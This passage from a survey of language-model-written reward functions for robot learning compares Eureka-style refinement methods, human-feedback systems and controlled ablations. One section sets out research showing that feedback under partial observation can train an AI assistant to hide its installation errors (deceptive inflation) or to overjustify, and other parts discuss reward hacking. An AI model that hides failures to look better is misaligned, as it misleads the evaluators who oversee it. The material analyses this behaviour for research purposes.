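and T is the number of steps in the rollout. The worst success has to earn more per step than the best failure. In practice, CARD accepts a program when at least about 80% of the comparisons come out right. If the program fails, CARD skips training and tells the model how often successes out-earned failures, with details of two rollouts.

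Dividing by length matters because many episodes end as soon as the robot succeeds. A success that earns 2 per step for 100 steps totals 200, while a failure that earns 0.5 per step for 500 steps totals 250. Without discounting, the success therefore has the higher average but the lower total. With discounting, the printed formula can let a useless reward pass. If a reward gives 1 at every step whatever the robot does, then at γ = 0.99, r̄ is about 0.63 for the 100-step success and 0.20 for the 500-step failure.

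A reward can also pass the test even if an agent can't learn from it. A sparse reward passes easily because it rewards only success. The test can catch a reward that favours failure, but it can't detect a way of exploiting the reward that appears in none of the old rollouts. It also needs at least one successful rollout to make a comparison.

If a program passes, CARD trains a policy with it and gives the language model two kinds of feedback. One is a record of training much like Eureka's reflection. The other lists rewards and observations at intervals from the rollouts with the highest and lowest returns. In a door-unlocking task, the first revision added a rotation component and made no difference. In the second, which followed feedback on the ranking of successes and failures, the model removed the rotation component, changed the gripping component and added a large bonus for success.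 The success rate then rose sharply.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD with GPT-4 on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, and it matched or beat the other automatic methods on all 12. It was comparable to or better than the expert reward on ten, including three where it was clearly better. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, against about 663,000 for Eureka. The Eureka figure assumes 96 queries, while Ma and colleagues' algorithm makes 80, but even with this correction Eureka uses 39 times as many tokens. Most of the reduction comes from writing one program per round. With one draft and two revisions, CARD needs at most three training runs, even if the check never rejects anything.

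Writing so few programs hurts performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared the methods under common conditions and found that CARD used about a tenth as many training steps as the others and performed worse, though by less than that difference would suggest. CARD also does not return to an earlier program when a revision is worse. When Sun and colleagues added a third revision, performance improved on two hard tasks but dropped considerably on two others, pressing a handle and turning a tap. Eureka would have kept the earlier program because it ranks its programs with F.

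### Letting the model write the metric

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) tries to remove the need for the metric F. Its system, LEARN-Opt, receives a plain-language description of the robot and its task, without source code or a metric. One model call extracts a list of the state variables and actions. Another writes eight reward programs, and the system trains a policy on each and records how that policy behaves.

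The model then chooses the best policy. It first reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a measurement, then writes code to calculate that measurement from the recordings and rank the policies by it. LEARN-Opt repeats this process three times to get three separate analysers, which vote on the winner. The winning program and its measurements go back to the model for the next batch, and LEARN-Opt uses the same analysers in all five rounds of refinement.

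Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and a newer release of Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. They gave Eureka human-written metrics. They then trained four new policies on each final reward and scored those policies with the same metrics.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, average run | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
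|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole: squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Hover a quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Open a cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

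The average run of either system was worse than the original reward on every task. The best of ten runs beat the original on four tasks for each system, although LEARN-Opt's margin on the cabinet task is small compared with the variation between training runs. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users need to run the search several times. But they used the human-written metrics to identify the best run, and LEARN-Opt is supposed to make those metrics unnecessary. Without such metrics, a user would have to pick a run some other way, and an arbitrary pick would on average do worse than the original reward.

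Human knowledge entered the experiment in other ways. The researchers settled on three analysers with one measurement each after testing which settings agreed best with the human metrics on three of the five tasks. They also wrote the robot descriptions partly from the environments' source code. The description for the pole task states that upright means a pole angle of zero, which is nearly the whole metric.

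A variant of LEARN-Opt that uses the human metrics did better on two tasks. The ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Results for the humanoid and the cabinet hardly changed, and those for the pole got slightly worse. A model can therefore invent a usable metric for some simple tasks, but with GPT-4.1-nano the whole system was far from reliable.

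### Coding agents that inspect the records

Other systems keep F and change what the model can learn from earlier attempts. Eureka's prompt contains one past program. *RF-Agent* (2026) keeps past programs in a tree and uses a fixed rule to choose which one to extend. Its prompts still contain Eureka-style training statistics, and some also include instructions to combine the best components of several programs or to reason from a program's ancestors.

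A fixed rule can waste a lot of evidence. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) examined a tree search of this kind on seven tasks with two robot hands. Of 684 programs, 77% neither improved on the best score so far nor appeared in a later prompt, so the model had no chance to learn from their failures.

Their own system, ARBO, uses a coding agent to refine the reward programs. The agent is a language model that can run shell commands, search folders and edit files. It works in a folder that contains the environment's code, every earlier reward program, and a log of scores, component curves and error messages. In a typical round, it reads the scores, examines the best program's curves, finds out why another crashed, and writes the next batch of programs. It also keeps notes on its diagnoses and plans. Training and scoring happen outside the folder, so the agent cannot edit the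 results or run the scorer.

One scripted rule remains. The agent has to try new designs for the first five rounds, and after that it refines the best one. If 20 rounds pass without an improvement, it has to start afresh for up to five rounds.

With the same model and 128 programs per task, ARBO reached an average success rate of 0.918 on ten two-handed tasks, compared with 0.792 for Eureka and between 0.640 and 0.741 for four more elaborate scripted searches. Li and colleagues report a gain of 29.9% over the average of the other five methods. The gain over Eureka alone is 16%. Much of the gain over Eureka comes from a few tasks, such as picking up an object and placing it in a bucket, where ARBO reached 0.984 and Eureka 0.527. These are the best scores seen during a search with one training seed, so they favour lucky runs for every method.

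ARBO's advantage depended on the task. In traffic signal control, where every step gives feedback about delays, all the methods had nearly the same final performance. On a simulated power grid, where a policy has to prevent blackouts for four weeks, policies trained with ARBO's reward completed the most scenarios, while those from most of the other methods completed none.

File access alone was not enough. Li and colleagues tested a standard coding agent, Codex, on the same task, with the same model and budget but without ARBO's framework. Codex matched ARBO on traffic signals but lost most of the gain on the power grid. Forcing ARBO to keep refining its best design, with no fresh starts, had a similar effect. ARBO achieved almost nothing with a model that does not reason before answering.

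ARBO's agent reads far more than Eureka's model. On the two-handed tasks, ARBO used about 199,000 tokens per program and Eureka about 7,400. But training and testing a policy took an hour on average, so 128 programs would take about 128 hours if run one at a time. ARBO scored higher after 64 programs than any other method did at the end, so the extra tokens could save a lot of computing.

Some agents work on more than the reward. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes agents that edit training code, launch experiments and inspect the logs. In one case, the logs showed that the critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward, was predicting returns poorly. In that situation, an agent that can only rewrite the reward function might keep changing it even though it was not the main problem.

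### Who still defines success

Most of these systems run without a person in the loop, but a person has usually written F beforehand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists 12 published methods that refine rewards through training. Eight of them, counting the automated version of one, choose between rewards by a benchmark score. CARD shows the model that score but does not rank its programs by it, and its check relies on the environment to label rollouts as successes or failures.

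A human-written F can be crude. Ma and colleagues' F for pouring water from a kettle checks only that the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, so a policy can count as successful without tipping the kettle. Automatic refinement cannot detect this, because every part of the search treats a high score as success. For hard-to-score behaviour, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic reflection with a person's comments.

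Newer agents can also write F. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a version of Eureka built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agent first builds the task environment and an evaluator, which then stay fixed while it searches for a reward. It tries two reward programs in each of two rounds and compares them by its own judgement instead of a set rule. This needs only four training runs, but a mistake in the evaluator would mislead the whole search, and the agent that made it would also be judging the results.

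On real robots, people can define success with examples instead of a formula. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent builds a reward function that detects from camera images whether a robot has fastened a zip tie. People record a few minutes of successes and failures, label them, and set targets for accuracy and speed. The agent tries different image-recognition prompts, crops and depth thresholds until the detector meets the targets. The agent can study the detector's errors on the labelled test images, but it is not allowed to train on those images or change how the test calculates accuracy.

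## Refinement by human feedback

For some behaviour nobody can write a usable F, but people know it when they see it. Anyone can tell that a humanoid's run looks wrong, even without a formula for a good gait. Several systems therefore ask people for help while the search is running. Human input reaches the reward code in four ways:

- **Written corrections.** A person watches a rollout and writes a comment, which goes into the prompt for the next program.
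- **Choices between videos.** A person picks the best and worst rollouts, and the language model sees the programs behind them.
- **A starting reward.** A person writes the first program and the model revises it.
- **Ratings as fitness.** People compare many pairs of rollouts, and the system turns their verdicts into a score that replaces F.

### Written corrections

In Text2Reward, a person comments on the policy after each training run. They see a video and the learning curve but no code, so in principle they don't need to know how to program. Xie and colleagues designed this step for incomplete instructions. Someone who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not think to mention the handle until they see the robot pulling at the edge of the door.

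Xie and colleagues tested the method on cube stacking, which GPT-4's first programs did not solve reliably. They gave two rounds of feedback to each of six programs, three written with a worked example in the prompt and three without. The success rate of the programs written with an example rose from zero to nearly one. The others improved much less, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of the first drafts. That makes sense, because a comment like "it never lets go of the cube" is useful only if the robot gets as far as stacking the cube, and a video of a flailing arm gives people little to comment on.

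In their other test, the instruction was for the four-legged ant robot to lie down, but it did not specify which way up. After watching the result, the user commented that the torso "should be top down, not bottom up", and the next program produced the intended pose. In the earlier test without feedback, the researchers counted 98% of the ant's attempts to lie down as successes. Either they ignored which way up the ant was, or they were testing a different program.

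The researchers gave all of this feedback themselves. They followed the rule against using the code, but they knew how such rewards work and what kind of comment would help GPT-4. The experiments therefore show that two good comments can fix a decent program, but not that an ordinary user would write good comments.

Ma and colleagues went further and taught a humanoid to run with no F at all. They changed Eureka to write one program per round instead of 16, and replaced the automatic reflection with a person's comment. The conversation produced five programs:

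| Program | Main change | What the humanoid did | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewards forward speed, with penalties for energy use and falling | Squat jumps | Make it look like running |
| 2 | Adds terms for alternating legs, keeping a foot down and an upright torso | "Duck walk" with a low torso | Make it run upright |
| 3 | Adds a height bonus and a penalty for a low torso | Hopped on one foot | Encourage upright running |
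| 4 | Adds terms for using both legs and against fast rotation | Not described | Put back the low-torso penalty |
| 5 | Restores that penalty | Ran | None |

Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that writing them would require no expertise. The last comment is an exception because it relies on knowing that GPT-4 had dropped the low-torso penalty while fixing the hopping. A person can learn that only from the code or from GPT-4's description of it. A user who saw only the video would not have known until the duck walk came back.

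The code also matches the comments less closely than its labels suggest. After the first comment, GPT-4 added a bonus for alternating leg movements, calculated as the difference between entries 12 and 13 of the robot's observation, a list of 108 numbers. Those entries are two neighbouring joint angles, probably not a matching pair from the two legs, and a robot could collect the bonus by holding the two joints at different angles without moving. The penalty for having both feet off the ground uses entries 54 and 55, which are forces at two joints, but the force sensors start at entry 75. The code also sums this penalty over all the robots that the simulator runs in parallel, so every robot gets the same penalty whatever it does.

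The humanoid's legs did alternate after this revision, but nothing in the code clearly explains why. Each program had only one training run, so the alternation may have been luck. The terms for torso height and posture, by contrast, use the correct entries.

Ma and colleagues showed 20 students who had no part in the research two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. The loss of speed isn't surprising, since F for this task measures only speed and so didn't steer the automatic search away from an ugly or unstable gait. The comments added something that F left out, and this took only five programs, while the automatic search could try up to 400. But all 20 students judged the same pair of videos, so their votes are good evidence that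 people prefer this runner to the other, but very weak evidence about how often a new conversation would go as well.

### Choosing between videos

Picking the better of two videos is easier than explaining what is wrong with one. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, built a system called In-Context Preference Learning around such choices. (This is a different Yu from the one behind Language to Rewards.)

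In each of five rounds, the language model writes six executable reward programs, and the system trains a policy on each. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. The next prompt contains the two corresponding programs, labelled as the good and bad examples, with a record of how their components changed during training. It also contains the records of earlier winners and a description of how each winner differed from the one before. The model must build on the good program, and it never receives a fitness score.

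Yu and colleagues measure human effort in pairwise comparisons. Each round takes nine comparisons, five to pick the best of six videos and four to pick the worst of the remaining five. Five rounds take 45, and choosing among the five winners at the end takes four more, for a total of 49.

In most of the published results, a script replaces the person and picks the policies with the highest and lowest F. Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three older methods that train a neural network to predict which behaviour people prefer. The older methods failed on most tasks when given 49 simulated comparisons, and even with 15,000 they did worse than ICPL on all seven of the harder tasks. The researchers conclude that ICPL reduces human effort by a factor of at least 30.

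Most of this saving comes from what GPT-4 learned in training and from the environment code in its prompt. When GPT-4 wrote the same number of programs without feedback, the best of them also beat the older methods given 15,000 comparisons on all seven tasks. The choices improved results further, for example raising the ant's score from 9.35 to 12.04.

It is less clear whether picking the worst video is worth the effort. In one test, Yu and colleagues removed both the bad program and the history of earlier rounds from the prompt. Scores rose slightly on three of the harder tasks and fell clearly on two.

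Five human volunteers with no experience of these tasks then made the choices on five of the tasks. Each score below is the best of five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | No feedback | Simulated choices | Real choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (negative distance from target) | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant (speed) | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand (successful turns in a row) | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
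| Allegro Hand (successful turns in a row) | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Yu and colleagues report that choices made by real people beat no feedback on three of the five tasks. The scores were higher on all five, but the gains for the humanoid and the Allegro Hand were only about 1%, much less than the variation between runs. People's choices also led to lower scores than the script's on every task except the quadcopter.

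Even the clearer gains may be partly due to a newer model rather than to human feedback. The sessions with real people used GPT-4o, while the simulated choices and the no-feedback scores came from an older version of GPT-4, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

In one volunteer's session with the humanoid, the search recovered from a wrong choice. The six policies in the first round had true scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94, which the volunteer could not see. The volunteer correctly ruled out two robots that mostly spun around, and noticed that two others were slow. But the last two ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer mistakenly picked the one that scored 4.52 as the faster. The chosen policies in the five rounds scored 4.52, 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98. The search probably recovered because the second-best program was still good enough to build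 on.

The same session also contains a fault that choosing between videos was unlikely to fix. The chosen programs subtract penalties for force, awkward poses and large actions, but each penalty has the form exp(−x) and so shrinks as x grows, like the spin penalties in Eureka's code. The reward therefore penalises gentle movement more than violent movement. In the first program, each of these terms subtracts at most 0.01, while running at a speed of 4 adds more than 50, so the error had no visible effect. It remained through at least four rounds, and GPT-4 even increased the weights. Yu and colleagues describe these terms as discouraging excessive force.

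ICPL's most convincing result is for a task with no F, making a humanoid "jump like a real human". The most common solution was to lift one leg, push off with the other and then lower the first leg. This gets the robot off the ground, so it would have passed a metric based on height, but it looks nothing like a human jump. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped.

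Twenty other volunteers compared this jump with the best one from a search without feedback, and 17 preferred the ICPL jump. The search without feedback was a strong baseline because it included 180 programs and a person picked the best video. If the volunteers had voted at random, ICPL would get 17 or more votes about once in 800 tries. As with the running humanoid, though, they compared only one pair of videos.

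### Starting from a human reward

People who already have a reward function can give it to the model to improve. Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's first batch of rewards with the benchmark's human-written reward, trained a policy on it, and had GPT-4 revise it as usual. On all the two-handed tasks they selected for this test, the revised reward beat both the human reward and Eureka starting from scratch, even when the human reward was poor.

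The largest printed improvement is for pouring from a kettle, where one revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. The human reward is

R = 1 + u − d₁ − d₂,

where d₁ is the total distance from the right hand's fingers to the kettle's handle, and d₂ is the total distance from the left hand's fingers to the bucket's handle. The term u is 0 until both totals are below 0.7. After that it is 0.5 − 2x, where x is the distance from the spout to the bucket's handle. If x is 0.4 when the hands get close enough, u becomes −0.3, so the policy loses reward for getting both hands into position.

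GPT-4 changed this to

R = 5u′ − 3(1 − exp(−0.1d₁)) − 2(1 − exp(−0.1d₂)),

where u′ is 1 − 2x under the same condition. Getting both hands into position now costs reward only if x is above 0.5. Moving the spout closer earns five times as much as before, while moving the right hand closer earns less than a third as much. The inputs are exactly the same as in the human version.

Based on results like these, Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which state variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. They reason that choosing variables is mostly common sense, while designing a reward takes experience with reinforcement learning.

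The second half of this hypothesis fits Booth and colleagues' grid-world study, in which most people with relevant training wrote a faulty reward for the harder layout even though they had only four numbers to choose. The first half has some support from a task in which two hands have to push two blocks to separate goals. The human reward measures each block's distance to its own goal, while the Eureka reward that Ma and colleagues print beside it measures one object's distance to both goals. The human chose better variables, although the Eureka code is much easier to read.

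The example of throwing an object from one hand to the other fits less well. The human reward is exp(−10d − 0.2θ), where d is the distance to the goal and θ is the rotation error. The fitness function F checks only the distance, so the person included a variable that F ignores. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but its new version, exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ), halves the weight on θ. The success rate rose from 33% to 64%, quite possibly because GPT-4 did not make the change it had described.

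The experiment doesn't really test the hypothesis, because a human reward gives GPT-4 a complete working program and the results of training on it, as well as a list of useful variables. To find out which of these helps, someone would have to give the model the list alone. The researchers who built the tasks also wrote the human rewards, so their choice of variables is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would pick.

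### Ratings as the fitness score

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) object that Eureka's need for F is close to circular, because someone who can write a good F could write a good reward just as easily. This isn't true of stacking cubes, where success is easy to check but hard to learn from, but it is closer to true of driving a car well, which was their main test. Their system, REvolve, uses human ratings as F.

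Each generation has 16 reward programs written by GPT-4 Turbo, with one policy trained on each. Ten people then judge 20 pairs of videos each, with every video lasting 30 to 40 seconds. For each pair, they pick the better video or declare a tie, and tick boxes to mark what they liked and what needs work. Over seven generations they make 1,400 judgements, compared with 49 in an ICPL run.

REvolve turns the verdicts into scores with the Elo system from chess. Every policy starts at 1500. When policies A and B meet, the expected result for A is

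E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)),

and A's score then changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A policy rated 1600 that meets one rated 1400 has an expected result of 0.76. It gains about 8 points for a win, and loses about 8 for a tie and about 24 for a defeat.

REvolve uses these scores to choose which programs to keep and which to use as parents for new ones. It divides its programs into 13 groups, and a new program joins its group only if it scores at least the group's average. To write a new program, GPT-4 either changes one component of an existing program or combines the best components of two, and programs with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents. The prompt also includes, as text, the comments that judges ticked about the parents. Because REvolve can return to programs that were above average but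 not the best, it is less likely to get stuck on one idea than Eureka, which builds only on the latest winner.

In the driving task, a simulated car has to travel through a neighbourhood for 1,000 steps without crashing. A new set of judges compared the best policy from each method:

| Driver | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Human | 1586 |
| REvolve | 1575 |
| REvolve with automatic feedback | 1529 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 |
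| Eureka with automatic feedback | 1411 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 |

The Elo formula predicts that REvolve's car would win about 48% of comparisons with the human driver, 57% with the automatic version of REvolve and 61% with Eureka using human feedback. The real differences may be larger, because all scores start at 1500 and need many comparisons to move apart. REvolve also came first on the other two tasks, making a humanoid run and making a robot hand open a door.

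Both REvolve and Eureka did better with human feedback than without it, even when Hazra and colleagues scored the policies with a handwritten fitness function, F. This is surprising because the automatic versions had optimised F. With human feedback, people ranked the programs instead of F, and comments about behaviour replaced training statistics. The comparison doesn't show which change helped, and it rests on only two random seeds.

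Hazra and colleagues then used the winning reward to train new cars in two unfamiliar settings. On a new landscape with marked lanes, REvolve's car lasted 1,146 of 1,500 steps on average, against 759 for Eureka's and 710 for the expert reward's. In heavier traffic, it lasted only 135 of 1,000 steps, against 99 for Eureka's and 71 for the expert reward's. The human driver finished every time. The researchers suspect the car's vision system failed to detect oncoming cars, which no reward could fix by itself.

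The heavy-traffic result is also a good argument against relying on a handwritten F. The human driver scored 0.75 on F and REvolve's car scored 0.68, although the car drove less than a seventh as far, measured in steps. Anyone watching the videos would see a much bigger gap between the two than these scores show.

### Few people and few rounds

The studies differ a lot in whom they asked and what they compared the result with:

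| Study and task | Human input | People | Rounds | Outcome | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, cube stacking | Written comments | The authors | 2 | Success from zero to nearly one with good first drafts, much less with poor ones | The same programs before feedback |
| Xie and colleagues, ant lying down | Written comment | The authors | 1 | Intended pose | The first policy |
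| Ma and colleagues, humanoid running | Written comments | Commenter not named; 20 students voted | 4 comments | Large majority preferred it; slower | Eureka's best automatic reward |
| Ma and colleagues, two-handed tasks | Starting reward | Benchmark designers | 5 | Better on every task tried | The human reward, and Eureka alone |
| Yu and colleagues, five benchmark tasks | Best and worst video | 5 volunteers | 5 | Better on three tasks, about equal on two | Same number of programs without feedback, from an older model |
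| Yu and colleagues, humanoid jumping | Best and worst video | 2 volunteers; 20 others voted | 6 | 17 of 20 votes | Best of 180 programs without feedback |
| Hazra and colleagues, driving | Pairwise ratings and ticked comments | 10 judges per generation; new judges at the end | 7 | Elo score of 1575 | 1529 with automatic feedback, 1499 for Eureka with human feedback |

Only REvolve pools the opinions of several people during the search. In the other studies, one person or the research team decides what counts as a good run or a good jump. That is fine if the robot is for that person, but it is a problem if the result is supposed to represent what people in general want. A vote at the end can reveal this problem but can't fix it. However, pooling opinions into a single Elo score hides disagreement, such as when half the judges like a cautious driver and half like a brisk one.

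Comments can also be too vague to act on. The third request in the humanoid conversation, "Encourage upright running behavior", doesn't specify which parts of the reward to change or keep, and GPT-4 removed the low-torso penalty in response. REvolve's tick boxes avoid vague wording, but they limit judges to the problems the designers anticipated.

Correcting these misunderstandings is slow because each round of feedback requires new training before a person can see its effect. Xie and colleagues needed between half an hour and ten hours to train a single policy on the benchmark that includes cube stacking. ICPL's volunteers waited several hours between rounds, and one run lasted two to three days. For REvolve's driving task, one generation took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, so seven generations would take about two weeks. People can therefore give only a handful of corrections.

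### What evaluators cannot see

More rounds of feedback would not help with something that never appears in the video. Yu and colleagues left one benchmark task out of their human trials because people could not tell from a video whether its four-legged robot was matching randomly chosen velocities. In the tasks they kept, the volunteers watched videos but did not see the measurements that the language model received, and the model was not given the videos.

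Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when people give feedback on behaviour that they only partly observe. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns a reward from people's choices and then trains a policy on it. The usual theory assumes that an evaluator sees everything and prefers run s to run s′ with probability

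P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(s) − G(s′)))),

where G is the true return and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better run. With enough choices, the system can work out G up to a constant, which is all it needs to find the best policy.

An evaluator who sees only an observation o has to guess what happened. Lang and colleagues represent the guess as a belief B(s | o), the probability the evaluator gives to each possible run s after seeing o. The evaluator then judges by the expected return,

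Ĝ(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s).

If the system treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, it learns Ĝ instead of G. Training then finds the policy whose runs look best to the evaluator, which may not be the best policy.

Their main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a failed installation is worth −5 and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. When an error message appears, the evaluator gives the run −5. When no message appears, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it failed and hid the error, so the expected return is 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Hiding the error raises the evaluator's estimate by 4 without improving the installation, so training rewards the assistant for hiding errors even if nobody intends any deception.

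Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such a policy goes wrong. In deceptive inflation, it makes its results look better than they are, as in this example. In overjustification, it makes its actual results worse in order to make a good impression, for instance by filling the screen with unnecessarily detailed logs. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that is optimal for Ĝ but not for G must do at least one of these relative to a policy that is optimal for G.

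The proof doesn't apply directly to reward code. In ICPL and REvolve, policies train on a program, not on people's judgements, and people only choose among the finished policies. Choosing among the 30 policies in an ICPL run or the 112 in a REvolve run still favours those that look good, though far less strongly than millions of training steps on Ĝ would. If one program teaches an arm to grasp a cube and another teaches it to hold its gripper where it only appears on camera to be grasping the cube, people may well pick the second, and the language model will build on it.

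Ten people are less likely than one to misjudge which humanoid runs faster, because their individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But if they all watch the same video and it hides the robot's grasp, they will all make the same mistake about the grasp. A second camera angle or a plot of the contact forces would help more than another ten judges.

Reading the reward code can reveal some faults that no video shows. Someone who read ICPL's humanoid programs, for example, could have found the reversed penalties in a few minutes. But reading code requires some knowledge of programming, and most of these methods were designed so that the person giving feedback would not need any.

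## How much of the improvement refinement causes

The evidence for refinement is usually that the last policy scores higher than the first, whether the feedback comes from people or from training statistics. But a refined program has other advantages over a first draft, and any of them could raise the score even if the feedback were useless.

| Rival explanation | Why the score might rise anyway | Control |
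|---|---|---|
| More attempts | A later program may just happen to be better | Ask for as many revisions, but leave out the useful feedback |
| More training | The search uses extra simulated episodes | Give the unrevised program the same total number of episodes |
| A fuller prompt | The revision prompt contains advice that the first prompt lacked | Put the same advice in the first prompt |
| Choosing the luckiest candidate | The search keeps the best of many scores | Write independent programs and keep the best, then retrain the winner |

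Ma and colleagues tested part of this when they compared Eureka with 32 first attempts. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran controls for all four explanations on the same two tasks. This is the most useful study on the question, but one of its main results is much less reliable than it looks.

### A debugging loop for grid worlds

The main tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the 7-by-7 patch of squares around it. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key and use it to reach an object in a locked room. Both tasks have sparse rewards, and an agent without shaping rarely learns either one.

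Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, writes a reward program, and the system trains a policy on it for 500 episodes as a probe. If the policy succeeds at least 95% of the time, the search stops. Otherwise Haiku receives its program, the success rate, the mean reward and any warnings, and writes a new version. After at most three revisions, the system trains a fresh policy on the last program for 3,000 episodes. The system uses the last program even if an earlier one did better in its probe, so unlike Eureka, it gains little from selecting the best program.

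Three automatic checks produce the warnings:

- Reward hacking: the mean reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%.
- Weak shaping: the mean reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%.
- Plateau: the success rate has stalled between 10% and 70% after more than 1,000 episodes. This check can never fire in a 500-episode probe.

Wang and colleagues chose these checks after reading one-shot programs and sorting their faults. The most damaging fault is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One DoorKey program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and its agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, walking forward forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. The interface includes a small memory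 that lasts for the whole episode, so a program can avoid this fault by rewarding each milestone only once.

The other common fault was misunderstanding the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions or reading a field that doesn't exist. A third fault, bonuses too small to guide the agent, was rarer and hard to tell apart from a training run that went badly. A language model that sorted the programs agreed with the researchers on 32 of the 34 it placed in the two common categories, but on only 71% across all categories.

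These are the average success rates over ten seeds, where each seed has its own reward program and its own training run:

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Handwritten reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

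On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did best without reward shaping. On three harder tasks, refinement did no better than one-shot generation. So most of the evidence that refinement helps comes from the first two rows.

Most of the one-shot programs for DoorKey must have worked either nearly every time or hardly ever. Their results have a standard deviation of 47 points, and the largest possible for ten results with the same average is about 52.

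In one DoorKey run, the first version of the program gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, and the probe policy succeeded 29% of the time. Haiku then dropped the holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further across the grid than before, which raised the rate to 67%. Larger milestone bonuses and more rewards for exploring brought it to 78%. The last version removed the exploration rewards and penalised the agent for standing still too long, and its policy reached 99%.

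The last step looks better than it is because the 99% was measured after 3,000 episodes of training and the other figures after 500. The success rate never fell below 20%, so none of the three warnings could have appeared in this run under the published thresholds. Haiku therefore had only its own code, two numbers and a short list of common faults, which is in every revision prompt but not in the one-shot prompt. The list includes advice against per-step bonuses, an explanation of two of the action numbers, and a suggestion to track the agent's position if the shaping is too weak.

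### Removing one advantage at a time

Each control removes or equalises one of the advantages. Here are the results for the two main tasks:

| Condition | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, 3,000 episodes | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One-shot, 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revised with numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised with numbers and the fixed list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
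| Best of three independent programs | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| One-shot with a full prompt | 79.2% | 52.1% |
| Refined with a full prompt | 94.6% | 46.5% |
| Refined, original system | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Extra training can't directly explain the gap between one-shot and refined programs, because the final policy gets 3,000 episodes in both of the original conditions. The probes use up to 1,500 more, but the system discards the policies they train. The control tests whether a one-shot program could have made better use of those extra episodes. It could not on DoorKey, but on KeyCorridor the longer run closed 24 of the 55 points between one-shot and refined. Without any shaping, agents trained for 4,500 episodes reached only 4.7% and 12.9%.

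Asking again is, by itself, a poor explanation for the gain. In the numbers-only control, Haiku received the success rate and mean reward, was told the results were suboptimal, and had to write a better program. This helped a little on DoorKey, but on KeyCorridor the average was lower than for one-shot programs.

Adding the fixed list of faults recovered most of the difference on both tasks. The full system, which also includes warnings about the program at hand, scored another 10 points higher on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither difference is statistically clear. One of the ten DoorKey seeds reached 1% with the fixed list and 100% with the full system, which accounts for 9.9 of the 10 points. Wang and colleagues see this as a hint that specific warnings can rescue a hard case, but it could just as easily be luck.

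In one comparison, Haiku wrote three programs independently, and the system ran a 500-episode probe on each and kept the best. This used as much training as refinement. It achieved 87% of refinement's gain on DoorKey, about half on KeyCorridor and all of it on UnlockPickup. None of the remaining differences from refinement is statistically clear.

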